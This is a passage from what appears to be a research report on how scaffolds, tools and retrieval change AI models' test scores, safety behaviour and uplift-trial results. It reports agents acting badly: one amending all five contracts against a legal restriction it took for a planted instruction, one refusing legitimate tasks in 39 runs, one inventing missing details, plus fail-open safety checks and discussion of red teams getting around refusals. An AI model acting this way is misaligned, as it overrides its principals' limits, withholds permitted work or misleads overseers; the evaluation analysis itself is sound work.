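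The differences between the two scaffolds were also fairly modest. Both let the agent inspect files, edit code and run tests. OpenHands gives each tool clearly named inputs and takes one action at a time, while Terminus 2 takes several commands in one structured reply. Xu and colleagues think these formats explain why some models did better in one scaffold than in the other. Claude Opus 4.7 coped with both, and took fewer than half as many turns in Terminus 2 as in OpenHands. This shows that a strong model can adapt to a different way of issuing commands, but the comparison did not test what happens when it loses a tool or access to what it has read.

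GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's strongest released model, and its ARC-AGI-3 score still rose by 37 points when the scaffold changed. Strong models evidently still benefit from better scaffolds. But one model's result can't show whether stronger models depend less on their scaffolds than weaker ones do. If weaker models gained 50 points from the same change, Astra would be less dependent. They might also gain almost nothing, because better memory is of little use to a model that cannot work out the rules of the game.

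Zeng and colleagues conclude that the leading models benefited more from context management than the open model DeepSeek-V3.2. This is true of two of the features they tested, the note-saving tool and a running count of the remaining context, which both raised the scores of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash but lowered DeepSeek's.

The pattern was different when the models could call tools from a program. DeepSeek's score rose by 13.3 points, from 10.7% to 24.0%, while GPT-5.2 gained 10.6 points and Gemini 3 Flash gained 9.4. With 75 test cases per condition, these gains are too close together to rank, but they do not suggest that DeepSeek, the weaker model, benefited less. DeepSeek may have lacked the judgement to keep notes or plan around a limit, whereas a program that shortens the tools' output helps even if the model uses that output no more skilfully.

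ClawsBench gives some support to both sides. The strongest performer, Claude Opus 4.6, gained more from the two additions together (63 points) than the weakest, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (39 points). However, either addition alone raised success to roughly 55% to 60% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Flash-Lite reached only 26% or 27% with the general rules alone.

A reasonable reading of all four studies is that better models can make up for clumsy scaffolds but not for missing information. A better model can adapt to an unfamiliar command format, but it can't use a manual it has never seen or a result that has dropped out of its context. If this is right, similar scores in two good scaffolds are weak evidence of how the same model would do in a poor one.

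### When tools lower the score

A scaffold with more tools can also make a model worse, as web search did in the estimation experiment in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, Microsoft Research, 2026) found the same effect in document editing. The researchers gave models pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense and then merging them back in date order. After ten pairs, or 20 edits, they measured how closely the document matched the original.

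Four OpenAI models edited documents with and without tools. Without tools, a model received every document in its prompt and wrote out the edited version. With tools, it could read and write files and run code.

| Model | Score without tools | Score with tools | Change in points | Edits made by running code alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5 | 68.3 | −3.2 | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1 | 63.4 | −2.7 | 39% |
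| GPT-5.1 | 60.5 | 52.1 | −8.4 | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5 | 40.4 | −9.1 | 10% |

All four models did worse with tools, by about 6 points on average, even though replacing one line with a program should be safer than rewriting the whole document. The tools provided no new information, because the models already had all the text without them. Using tools also added several steps to each edit and gave the models two to five times as much text to read, which itself leads to mistakes.

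Laban and colleagues had also left out edits that a short program could do, such as sorting a spreadsheet. The remaining edits required understanding the text, so models often rewrote files directly even when they could run code. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 used code more often and lost less than the two older models. This doesn't show that using code caused the difference, because only four models were compared and the newer ones also edited better without tools.

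The researchers describe their scaffold as basic and suggest that a more sophisticated one might do better, so the result does not settle how well agents handle document work in general. It shows that adding tools can hurt performance when the model already has everything it needs and the tools are awkward to use.

Even a scaffold built by a model's own developer may not suit the model. In Zeng and colleagues' office tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 34.0% in a plain loop but 26.7% in Claude Agent, which Anthropic built. In Claude Agent, the model often handed work to subagents (copies that work in parallel) without giving them the tools they needed. It then had to start again with much of its context used up, and it sometimes invented missing details. The same model scored 49.3% with Anthropic's version of calling tools from a program. With 75 test cases, the 7-point drop from the plain loop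 could be chance, but the 15-point rise is less likely to be.

### Plain retrieval against an agent that searches

The word "retrieval" covers systems with very different results. In *MuninAI*, Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) tested a research assistant they had built at Leipzig University. They used 199 questions about biology papers, all of which were in the assistant's library, to compare the model alone with three ways of giving it access to the literature.

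In plain retrieval, the software put the five best-matching abstracts into the prompt, and the model answered once. The agent could search repeatedly, read whole papers and run code. The researchers tested the agent with and without web access.

| Model | Alone | Plain retrieval | Agent without web | Agent with web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.7% | 10.1% | 48.2% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 33.7% | 12.6% | 70.4% | 86.9% |
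| Qwen3.8-27B | 38.7% | 21.1% | 66.3% | 87.4% |

Plain retrieval lowered every model's score, while the full agent, which also retrieves documents, raised it. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the score fell 31 points with plain retrieval and rose 16 points with the full agent.

The models lost points for different reasons. With plain retrieval, gpt-oss-20b ended 162 of its 199 turns without a final answer. It gave a definite answer only 25 times and was right in 20 of those cases, so its low score mostly reflects missing replies. The two Qwen models did reply, but they often declined to answer when the abstracts lacked a detail, even though they could have answered some of those questions correctly from memory.

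An agent in the same position can search again or open the full paper. Web access also accounted for part of the agent's advantage. Without the web, gpt-oss-20b scored 7.5 points higher as an agent than alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The Qwen models did far better as agents than alone, even without the web.

Fischer and colleagues compared their own product with a simple alternative. They used the same retrieval prompt for every model and did not adapt it to reduce the missing replies. A version that supplied full papers, or told the model to answer from memory when the abstracts did not help, might have done much better. The results are good evidence that poor retrieval can hide knowledge a model has, but they do not show that every single-step retrieval system does so.

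### Do refusals and caution carry over from chat?

Developers often test in chat whether a model refuses harmful requests, then also release it inside an agent. It is hard to tell whether the agent will refuse them too, partly because an agent that cannot complete a harmful task may appear safe.

ClawsBench shows how misleading this can be. In OpenClaw without the additions, agents took harmful actions in 0% to 4% of the runs on the safety tasks, compared with 7% to 23% with the additions. But the agents without the additions did little harm because they got little done at all. They completed no more than 2% of these runs safely, compared with 26% to 50% with the additions.

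The two additions seem to have affected safety differently. In the combinations of model and scaffold where Li and colleagues tested them separately, the service instructions generally raised the rate of unsafe actions, and the general rules, five of which concern safety, offset part of the increase. But in at least one combination, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in OpenClaw, the rate was higher with both additions (23% of runs) than with the service instructions alone (18%).

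The safety rules could also backfire. In one task, a legal document prohibited amending any contracts until the client had been told. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Claude Code, noticed this restriction but mistook it for a planted instruction, which its rules required it to ignore, and changed all five contracts. A test that only checked whether the model spotted the restriction would have counted this run as a success.

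The scaffold's own controls also matter. With only the service instructions added, Flash-Lite took unsafe actions in 48% of runs in Google's coding agent Gemini CLI and 18% of runs in OpenClaw. Li and colleagues examined the source code and attributed the gap to Gemini CLI's "fail-open" design, in which an action can go ahead when a safety check fails. By default, OpenClaw blocks all but six shell commands. With both additions present, Claude Code and Codex had rates within 3 percentage points of OpenClaw's, so model developers' own scaffolds are not less safe in general.

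GPT-5.4's refusals also differed between scaffolds. In OpenClaw, it refused to continue in 39 runs after one of the imitation services displayed a warning that authentication was disabled. In Codex, it continued after the same warning. GPT-5.4's low rate of unsafe actions is therefore partly due to its refusing to work. The refusals show that a model's caution can depend on its scaffold, but they were mistakes on tasks the model was supposed to do, so they are weak evidence about how it would treat a hazardous request.

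ClawsBench compares agents with one another, not with a chatbot. Its safety tasks were also designed to provoke harmful actions, so the rates of such actions could be lower in everyday use. A direct comparison would give one model the same harmless requests and the same restrictions in chat, with retrieval and as an agent. It would count refusals, failures and harmful actions separately, because a single "safe" score would again reward an agent for doing nothing.

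The Leipzig study comes closer to such a comparison, but it recorded how often a model declined to answer for lack of evidence, not how often it refused harmful requests.

| Share of questions declined | Alone | Plain retrieval | Agent with web |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3% | 6% | 34% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 23% | 75% | 7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% | 50% | 8% |

How often a model declined without tools was a poor predictor of how often it declined with them. gpt-oss-20b declined least often when working alone and most often as an agent, while Qwen3.6-35B did the opposite. Declining more often helped reduce gpt-oss-20b's wrong answers from 87 to 13. The Qwen agents also gave far fewer wrong answers than the models alone, mainly because they could find the right ones.

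Fischer and colleagues also asked the agents about 100 papers that do not exist. One Qwen agent correctly declined 98 times and the other all 100, and no agent cited a paper from the library as if it were the missing one. The researchers did not put these questions to the models alone, so the test cannot show whether the scaffold made them more careful. With gpt-oss-20b, 20 of the 100 runs ended in an empty reply. The researchers left these undecided instead of counting them as refusals, since a model may return nothing for reasons unrelated to caution.

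## Matching a test to a chat product, an API or an agent

A deployment surface is a way people reach a model, such as a chat app, an API or a coding agent. The same model can have different tools on each surface, and different people choose them. To know which products a test result applies to, a reader has to know who controls the tools and whether those tools can change after the test.

### Who controls the tools

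In a chat app, the developer builds the tools and decides who gets them. Users may be able to turn search off or pick a research mode, but they mostly choose from the options the developer offers.

An API lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. The customer can attach tools, such as a company database or a program that controls laboratory equipment, and write a loop that turns the model into an agent. The developer can test the model with its own tools before launch, but has to guess what customers will build.

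A coding agent comes with a scaffold and can usually run commands on the user's computer, so its abilities depend partly on that computer's software, files and network access. An agent that cannot install a protein-design program on one machine may find it already installed on another.

With downloadable weights, whoever runs the model controls the tools, the scaffold and the safeguards, and can also train the model further.

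| Surface | Who chooses the tools | What the developer can change after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Chat app | The developer, with some choices left to the user | Model, tools and safeguards |
| API | The customer | Model, safeguards and its own tools, but not the customer's software |
| Coding agent | The developer and the user | Model, scaffold and safeguards, but not the user's computer |
| Downloadable weights | Whoever runs the model | Nothing in copies that people already have |

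### One model name, several systems

Products also change while their names stay the same. In *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (2025), 20 students learned about the internet and the power grid, using ChatGPT for one topic and Google for the other. The researchers note that recent versions of ChatGPT can retrieve outside sources, but the version available during the study could not. Applying the result to ChatGPT today would mean applying a chat-only result to a product that can search.

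The same model can have different abilities depending on which company provides it, even with the same tools. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, warns evaluators about this in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). One provider may allow a shorter context than another, or may store the model's numbers less precisely to save computing power. The Network advises evaluators to record which provider they used, compare some early results with published scores and investigate any large gap.

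A developer that offers one model on three surfaces, each with search on or off, code execution on or off, and two levels of safeguards, has 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 systems under one model name. Nobody is going to run 24 human trials, so evaluators have to choose which systems to test. There are three main views on how to choose.

### Test the product as shipped

One view is that evaluators should test what people will use, with its normal tools, interface and safeguards. The International Network recommends that test conditions reflect real use as far as is practical. Its guidance covers automated tests and leaves out human uplift studies, but the reasoning applies at least as well to those studies, because their results depend on the interface as well as the model.

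Matching a test to a specific product makes the result easy to apply, because a reader can see which product it covers. Outside researchers can repeat the test without special access. The approach also suits decisions about a single product. For example, a developer that wants to know whether adding web search to its chat app would increase risk can test the app with and without search and change nothing else.

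A person planning an attack can choose whichever chat product, API or agent helps most. If a developer tests only its chat app but releases the same model through an API on the same day, the test shows little about what customers could build. A low score may also mean only that the model refused, and someone may later find a way around the refusals. Testing the shipped product is therefore a good way to learn about ordinary use but not about determined misuse.

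### Test the strongest scaffold a relevant user could build

Another view is that evaluators should give the model the best tools and scaffold that a relevant user could obtain. METR's elicitation guidelines take this approach because, once many people can use a model, some will try many ways to get more out of it. At a minimum, METR wants the model to be able to reason in writing, run commands and see their output, and handle tasks too long for its context window.

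The evaluators then look at why the model fails and sort the failures into three types:

- Spurious failures have a simple fix that would work on almost any task. For example, the model refuses, or the instructions give it the wrong format for a command.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept.
- Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. An agent that checks every step may avoid mistakes but run out of tokens.

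Evaluators use a set of practice tasks to work on spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs. In the final test, they still correct spurious failures but leave in any remaining real ones. They can either correct tradeoffs in the final test or try to fix them beforehand and accept what is left.

METR's guidelines list poor tooling as a possible cause of spurious failures. If a chat-only model writes a nearly correct program but cannot run it to find the mistake, the missing tool would probably count as a flaw in the test under the guidelines, and the evaluator would have to add code execution and try again. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way when it wrote the guidelines, which it describes as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

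The strongest scaffold available to one user may be out of reach for another. The AI Security Institute points out that malicious actors differ in their technical skill at elicitation, in the subject knowledge they need to write prompts and judge answers, and in their computing resources. A novice with a chat app will not build a team of cooperating agents, but he may be able to download one, so evaluators should consider what a user could obtain as well as what he could build.

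Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains when such a test can support a claim about the most a user could achieve. In the test, a red team plays the part of real attackers. If the model and its surroundings stay fixed, the claim depends mainly on whether the red team has more labour and skill than the attackers it represents. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber all the lone terrorists likely to try and are more skilled.

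Having many evaluators isn't enough on its own, since 100 contractors may share the same blind spot. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably do better than amateurs but may not match a state. They also think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important routes to harm or fail to draw out everything a model can do. Their standard is demanding because it would require evaluators to find every route an attacker could.

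Even with the best scaffold, a test may understate what a model could do, because further training can improve the model at a particular task. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a former OpenAI employee argues that companies should train and test versions specialised in the dangerous task. He writes that only OpenAI had committed to doing so, and that its public reports did not make clear whether it had followed through. Further training matters most for models with downloadable weights, which anyone with enough skill and computing power can train, and less for a chat app whose users cannot change the model.

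The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) asks AI developers that sign it to test each model with elicitation skills that match those of the relevant misusers, and with the tools and scaffolding that match its expected use. A chat-only test would therefore probably be inadequate for a model that its developer plans to put in a coding agent.

### Add a safety margin and test again

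The third view starts from the fact that nobody can test a scaffold that does not exist yet. Redwood Research accepts that a red team cannot substitute for the whole machine-learning research community. It suggests forecasting improvements and repeating the tests as scaffolds and training methods advance, so that each test only has to cover the period until the next one.

A commenter on the former OpenAI employee's post similarly argues that the most capable version of a model does not exist when the company releases it. The former employee agrees, but replies that companies sometimes already have specialised versions internally and do not seem to test those either. Uncertainty about future scaffolds is a poor reason to leave an available tool out of a test.

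New tools are a reason to repeat a test. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists web search or other software links, longer contexts and new elicitation methods among the changes after release that could justify repeating a test. The European Commission's code cites access to additional tools as an example of a change that may require a developer to update its safety report. A developer that makes such a change deliberately should finish updating the report before releasing the change.

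Retesting helps only if the developer can act on the result. The developer can remove a tool from a chat app, tighten the safeguards on an API or withdraw a model from both. If the weights are downloadable, a worrying result six months after release may help governments and laboratories prepare, but the developer cannot recall the copies. Downloadable weights therefore need a wider safety margin, which the developer has to set before release.

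The margin a developer should allow for better scaffolding depends heavily on which study it is based on. Suppose a developer considers a score of 60% on a cyber test dangerous, and its model scores 25%. In METR's 2024 study of GPT-4, a more elaborate scaffold added 8 percentage points. With a margin of that size, the model would reach 33% and look safe. But Project Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score on the buffer overflow tests from the 5% that Meta had published to 71%. Adding that 66-point margin would bring the developer's model to 91%, well above the danger threshold.

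The two gains come from different tasks, so neither can be used directly as a margin. One likely reason for the gap, though, is that METR's simplest agent could already run code, while Meta's original prompt allowed neither tools nor written reasoning. A chat-only test of a task like this needs such a wide margin that almost any score would count as dangerous, which would make the test nearly useless. Adding the tools is more practical than guessing their effect. A margin makes more sense when the test already uses a strong scaffold, because it then has to cover only later improvements.

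### What it costs to elicit too much

A very strong test can overstate the risk from ordinary users. Suppose an agent attempts a task 100 times. It succeeds in 30 runs, fails in 20 because of a badly formatted command and in 50 because it reasons wrongly. Under METR's guidelines, evaluators can fix the problem in the 20 spurious failures and either rerun the task or continue from that point, or they can count those runs as successes.

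If an agent completes 30 of 100 test runs and scaffold faults stop another 20, its score is 30%. Counting those 20 as successes raises the score to 50%, but some of them would have failed later for another reason. If half would have, fixing the scaffold and rerunning them gives 40%. All three figures can be useful, but only the 30% describes the results for someone who uses the agent as it comes and cannot repair the scaffold.

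OpenAI made a similar adjustment when it counted every refusal by GPT-Rosalind-6 as a correct answer. That is a sensible precaution for a developer deciding how much protection a model needs. But the adjusted score doesn't measure an ordinary customer's success rate, because the customer sees the refusals, and the model might have answered wrongly if it hadn't refused.

Overstating risk causes practical problems. A developer may block harmless questions from biology students, or keep a useful tool from researchers who would have gained more from it than any attacker. It may also spend its safety budget on the wrong threat. If it has already treated a weak model as dangerous, people may take less notice when it warns them about a later model that is dangerous.

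Evaluators may adjust prompts and tools to suit the particular test questions, producing high scores that the model can't match on new ones. To prevent this, the International Network recommends three separate sets of questions: a handful for exploration, typically 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score. With 100 questions, that might be 5, 70 and 25. The final score would be fairer but much less precise. If a model got about half of the 25 questions right, its score would have a 95% interval of about 20 percentage points either way.

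METR also warns about memorised answers and faulty scoring, but it makes successes harder to throw out than failures. It says evaluators should alter and rerun a task after a suspicious success only if the task has a clear bug or people now find it much easier than the original testers did. Without this rule, a developer could make its model look safer by dismissing the model's successes as spurious. The rule is reasonable for a safety test, but it will tend to make the final score too high.

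These drawbacks are a reason to publish two scores, one for the product as shipped and one for the strongest scaffold the evaluators could build. When a program marks the answers, the second run often takes little extra work. In a human trial, it requires another group of participants, so researchers may have to choose which system to test. For a decision about release, the tool-enabled system is usually the better choice, because a chat-only result leaves more of the risk unmeasured.

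### What STREAM asks developers to report

This helps only readers who can tell which system the evaluators tested. STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, sets a minimum requirement for each item and a stricter one for full credit.

| Item | Minimum | Additional detail for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the developer tested, and whether any was identical to the released one | An estimate of the difference in ability if the released version was not tested |
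| Safeguards | Which were active, and whether testers tried to get past them | How hard they tried, or why they did not |
| Tools and scaffold | Whether the model had any, such as web search; for agents, an outline of both | A detailed description, including token or time limits and sampling settings |
| Other test conditions | Results with, for example, different tools or safeguards, or a statement that nobody ran such tests | Summary figures, or the reason for not running the tests |

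McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing models both with and without safeguards, partly because removing safeguards does not always raise the score. On two chemical and biological tests in one OpenAI model card, the version with safeguards scored higher. The training that makes a model more willing to answer may also make it slightly less capable.

A developer could get full credit on all four items with a chat-only test by stating that the model had no tools, describing the rest of the setup and explaining why it did not test other conditions. STREAM deliberately grades only the reporting and leaves readers to judge the quality of the test. Still, a company could advertise full marks for a test that provides very little evidence about its coding agent.

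When details of a scaffold could help an attacker, developers can give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about them. Whether a model could search the web or run code is rarely that sensitive, so safety is a weak reason not to report it.

STREAM's first version offers only preliminary guidance on human uplift studies, but its items on versions, safeguards and tools apply to these studies with little change. A report on a human trial also has to describe the participants and the comparison arm.

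### Rewriting the claim about GPT-4

OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" names the model and a rough size of effect. A version that also gives the conditions could read:

In a trial published in January 2024, biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience worked alone for up to five hours on five written tasks about creating a biological threat. All of them had the internet, and one group also had a research-only GPT-4, which rarely refused and could not search the web or run code. That group scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

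The students used the standard GPT-4 with its safeguards, so their results need a separate claim. A complete version of either claim would also give the exact model release and a confidence interval.

I cut "at most" because the model had no tools, and "mild" because readers can judge the size of the difference themselves.

| System | Does the claim about the biologists cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
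| Research-only GPT-4, chat-only | Yes, for similar users and tasks | OpenAI tested this system |
| Standard GPT-4, chat-only | Indirectly | It refused more, so experts might have gained less |
| GPT-4 through an API, with no tools attached | Indirectly | The release and the filters may differ |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4, browsing and code execution | No | The model could use tools |
| GPT-4 in a customer's agent | No | The customer added tools and a scaffold |
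| ChatGPT agent | No | Both the model and the tools are different |
| A downloadable model | No | It is a different model, and users can remove its safeguards |

The claim directly covers only one system, which the public could not use. The students had the standard model, so the claim about them comes closer to describing a real product, but it also stops applying once a user turns on browsing or code execution.

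The rewritten claim is far too long for a headline, but a shorter version could keep the most important conditions: "GPT-4 without web search or code execution gave no statistically significant uplift on written biology tasks in a 2024 trial." A reader who remembers only that sentence would at least know not to apply the result to an agent.

### The missing trial of chat against tools

Nobody appears to have published a human trial that compares chat-only and tool-enabled access to the same model on a biological or cyber task, although a limited search could have missed one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* compared the internet alone with the internet plus models, and the other trials of hazardous tasks have the same basic design. The study of clinical visit preparation compared a chatbot with agents, but on a task unrelated to misuse.

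*Collaborative Search Meets Large Language Models* (2026) offers another partial model. In the study, 80 students worked in pairs, and each pair did four search tasks, one with Google and one with each of three AI agents. The agents differed by more than a single tool, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of search. Students also could not search for themselves while using an agent. The study therefore tests AI as a replacement for ordinary search, whereas uplift trials let the AI group keep the internet.

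Its design could save a tool trial a lot of participants, though. If each person does one task with the chat-only model and a different task with the tool-enabled one, researchers can compare her with herself, and differences in skill between people matter less. For an outcome such as an accuracy score, the number of people needed is roughly:

People needed when each uses both systems = people needed in two separate groups × (1 − *r*) / 2

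Here, *r* is the correlation between a person's scores on the two tasks. If *r* is 0.5, a trial that would need 400 people split into two groups needs only about 100, each doing two tasks instead of one.

The tasks have to be about equally hard, and researchers should randomise both the order of the systems and which task is paired with which system. *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* did this with its two tools and two topics. Randomising the order would deal with practice effects like the one that may have affected Meta's cyber trial, but participants could still carry over what one system showed them. Someone who sees an agent find a useful database in the first task can go straight to it when using the chat-only model in the second, which would make that model look better than it is. The design suits tasks that take a few hours at a computer, but it hardly suits an eight-week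 laboratory trial, because a participant who has learned to grow cells cannot become a novice again.
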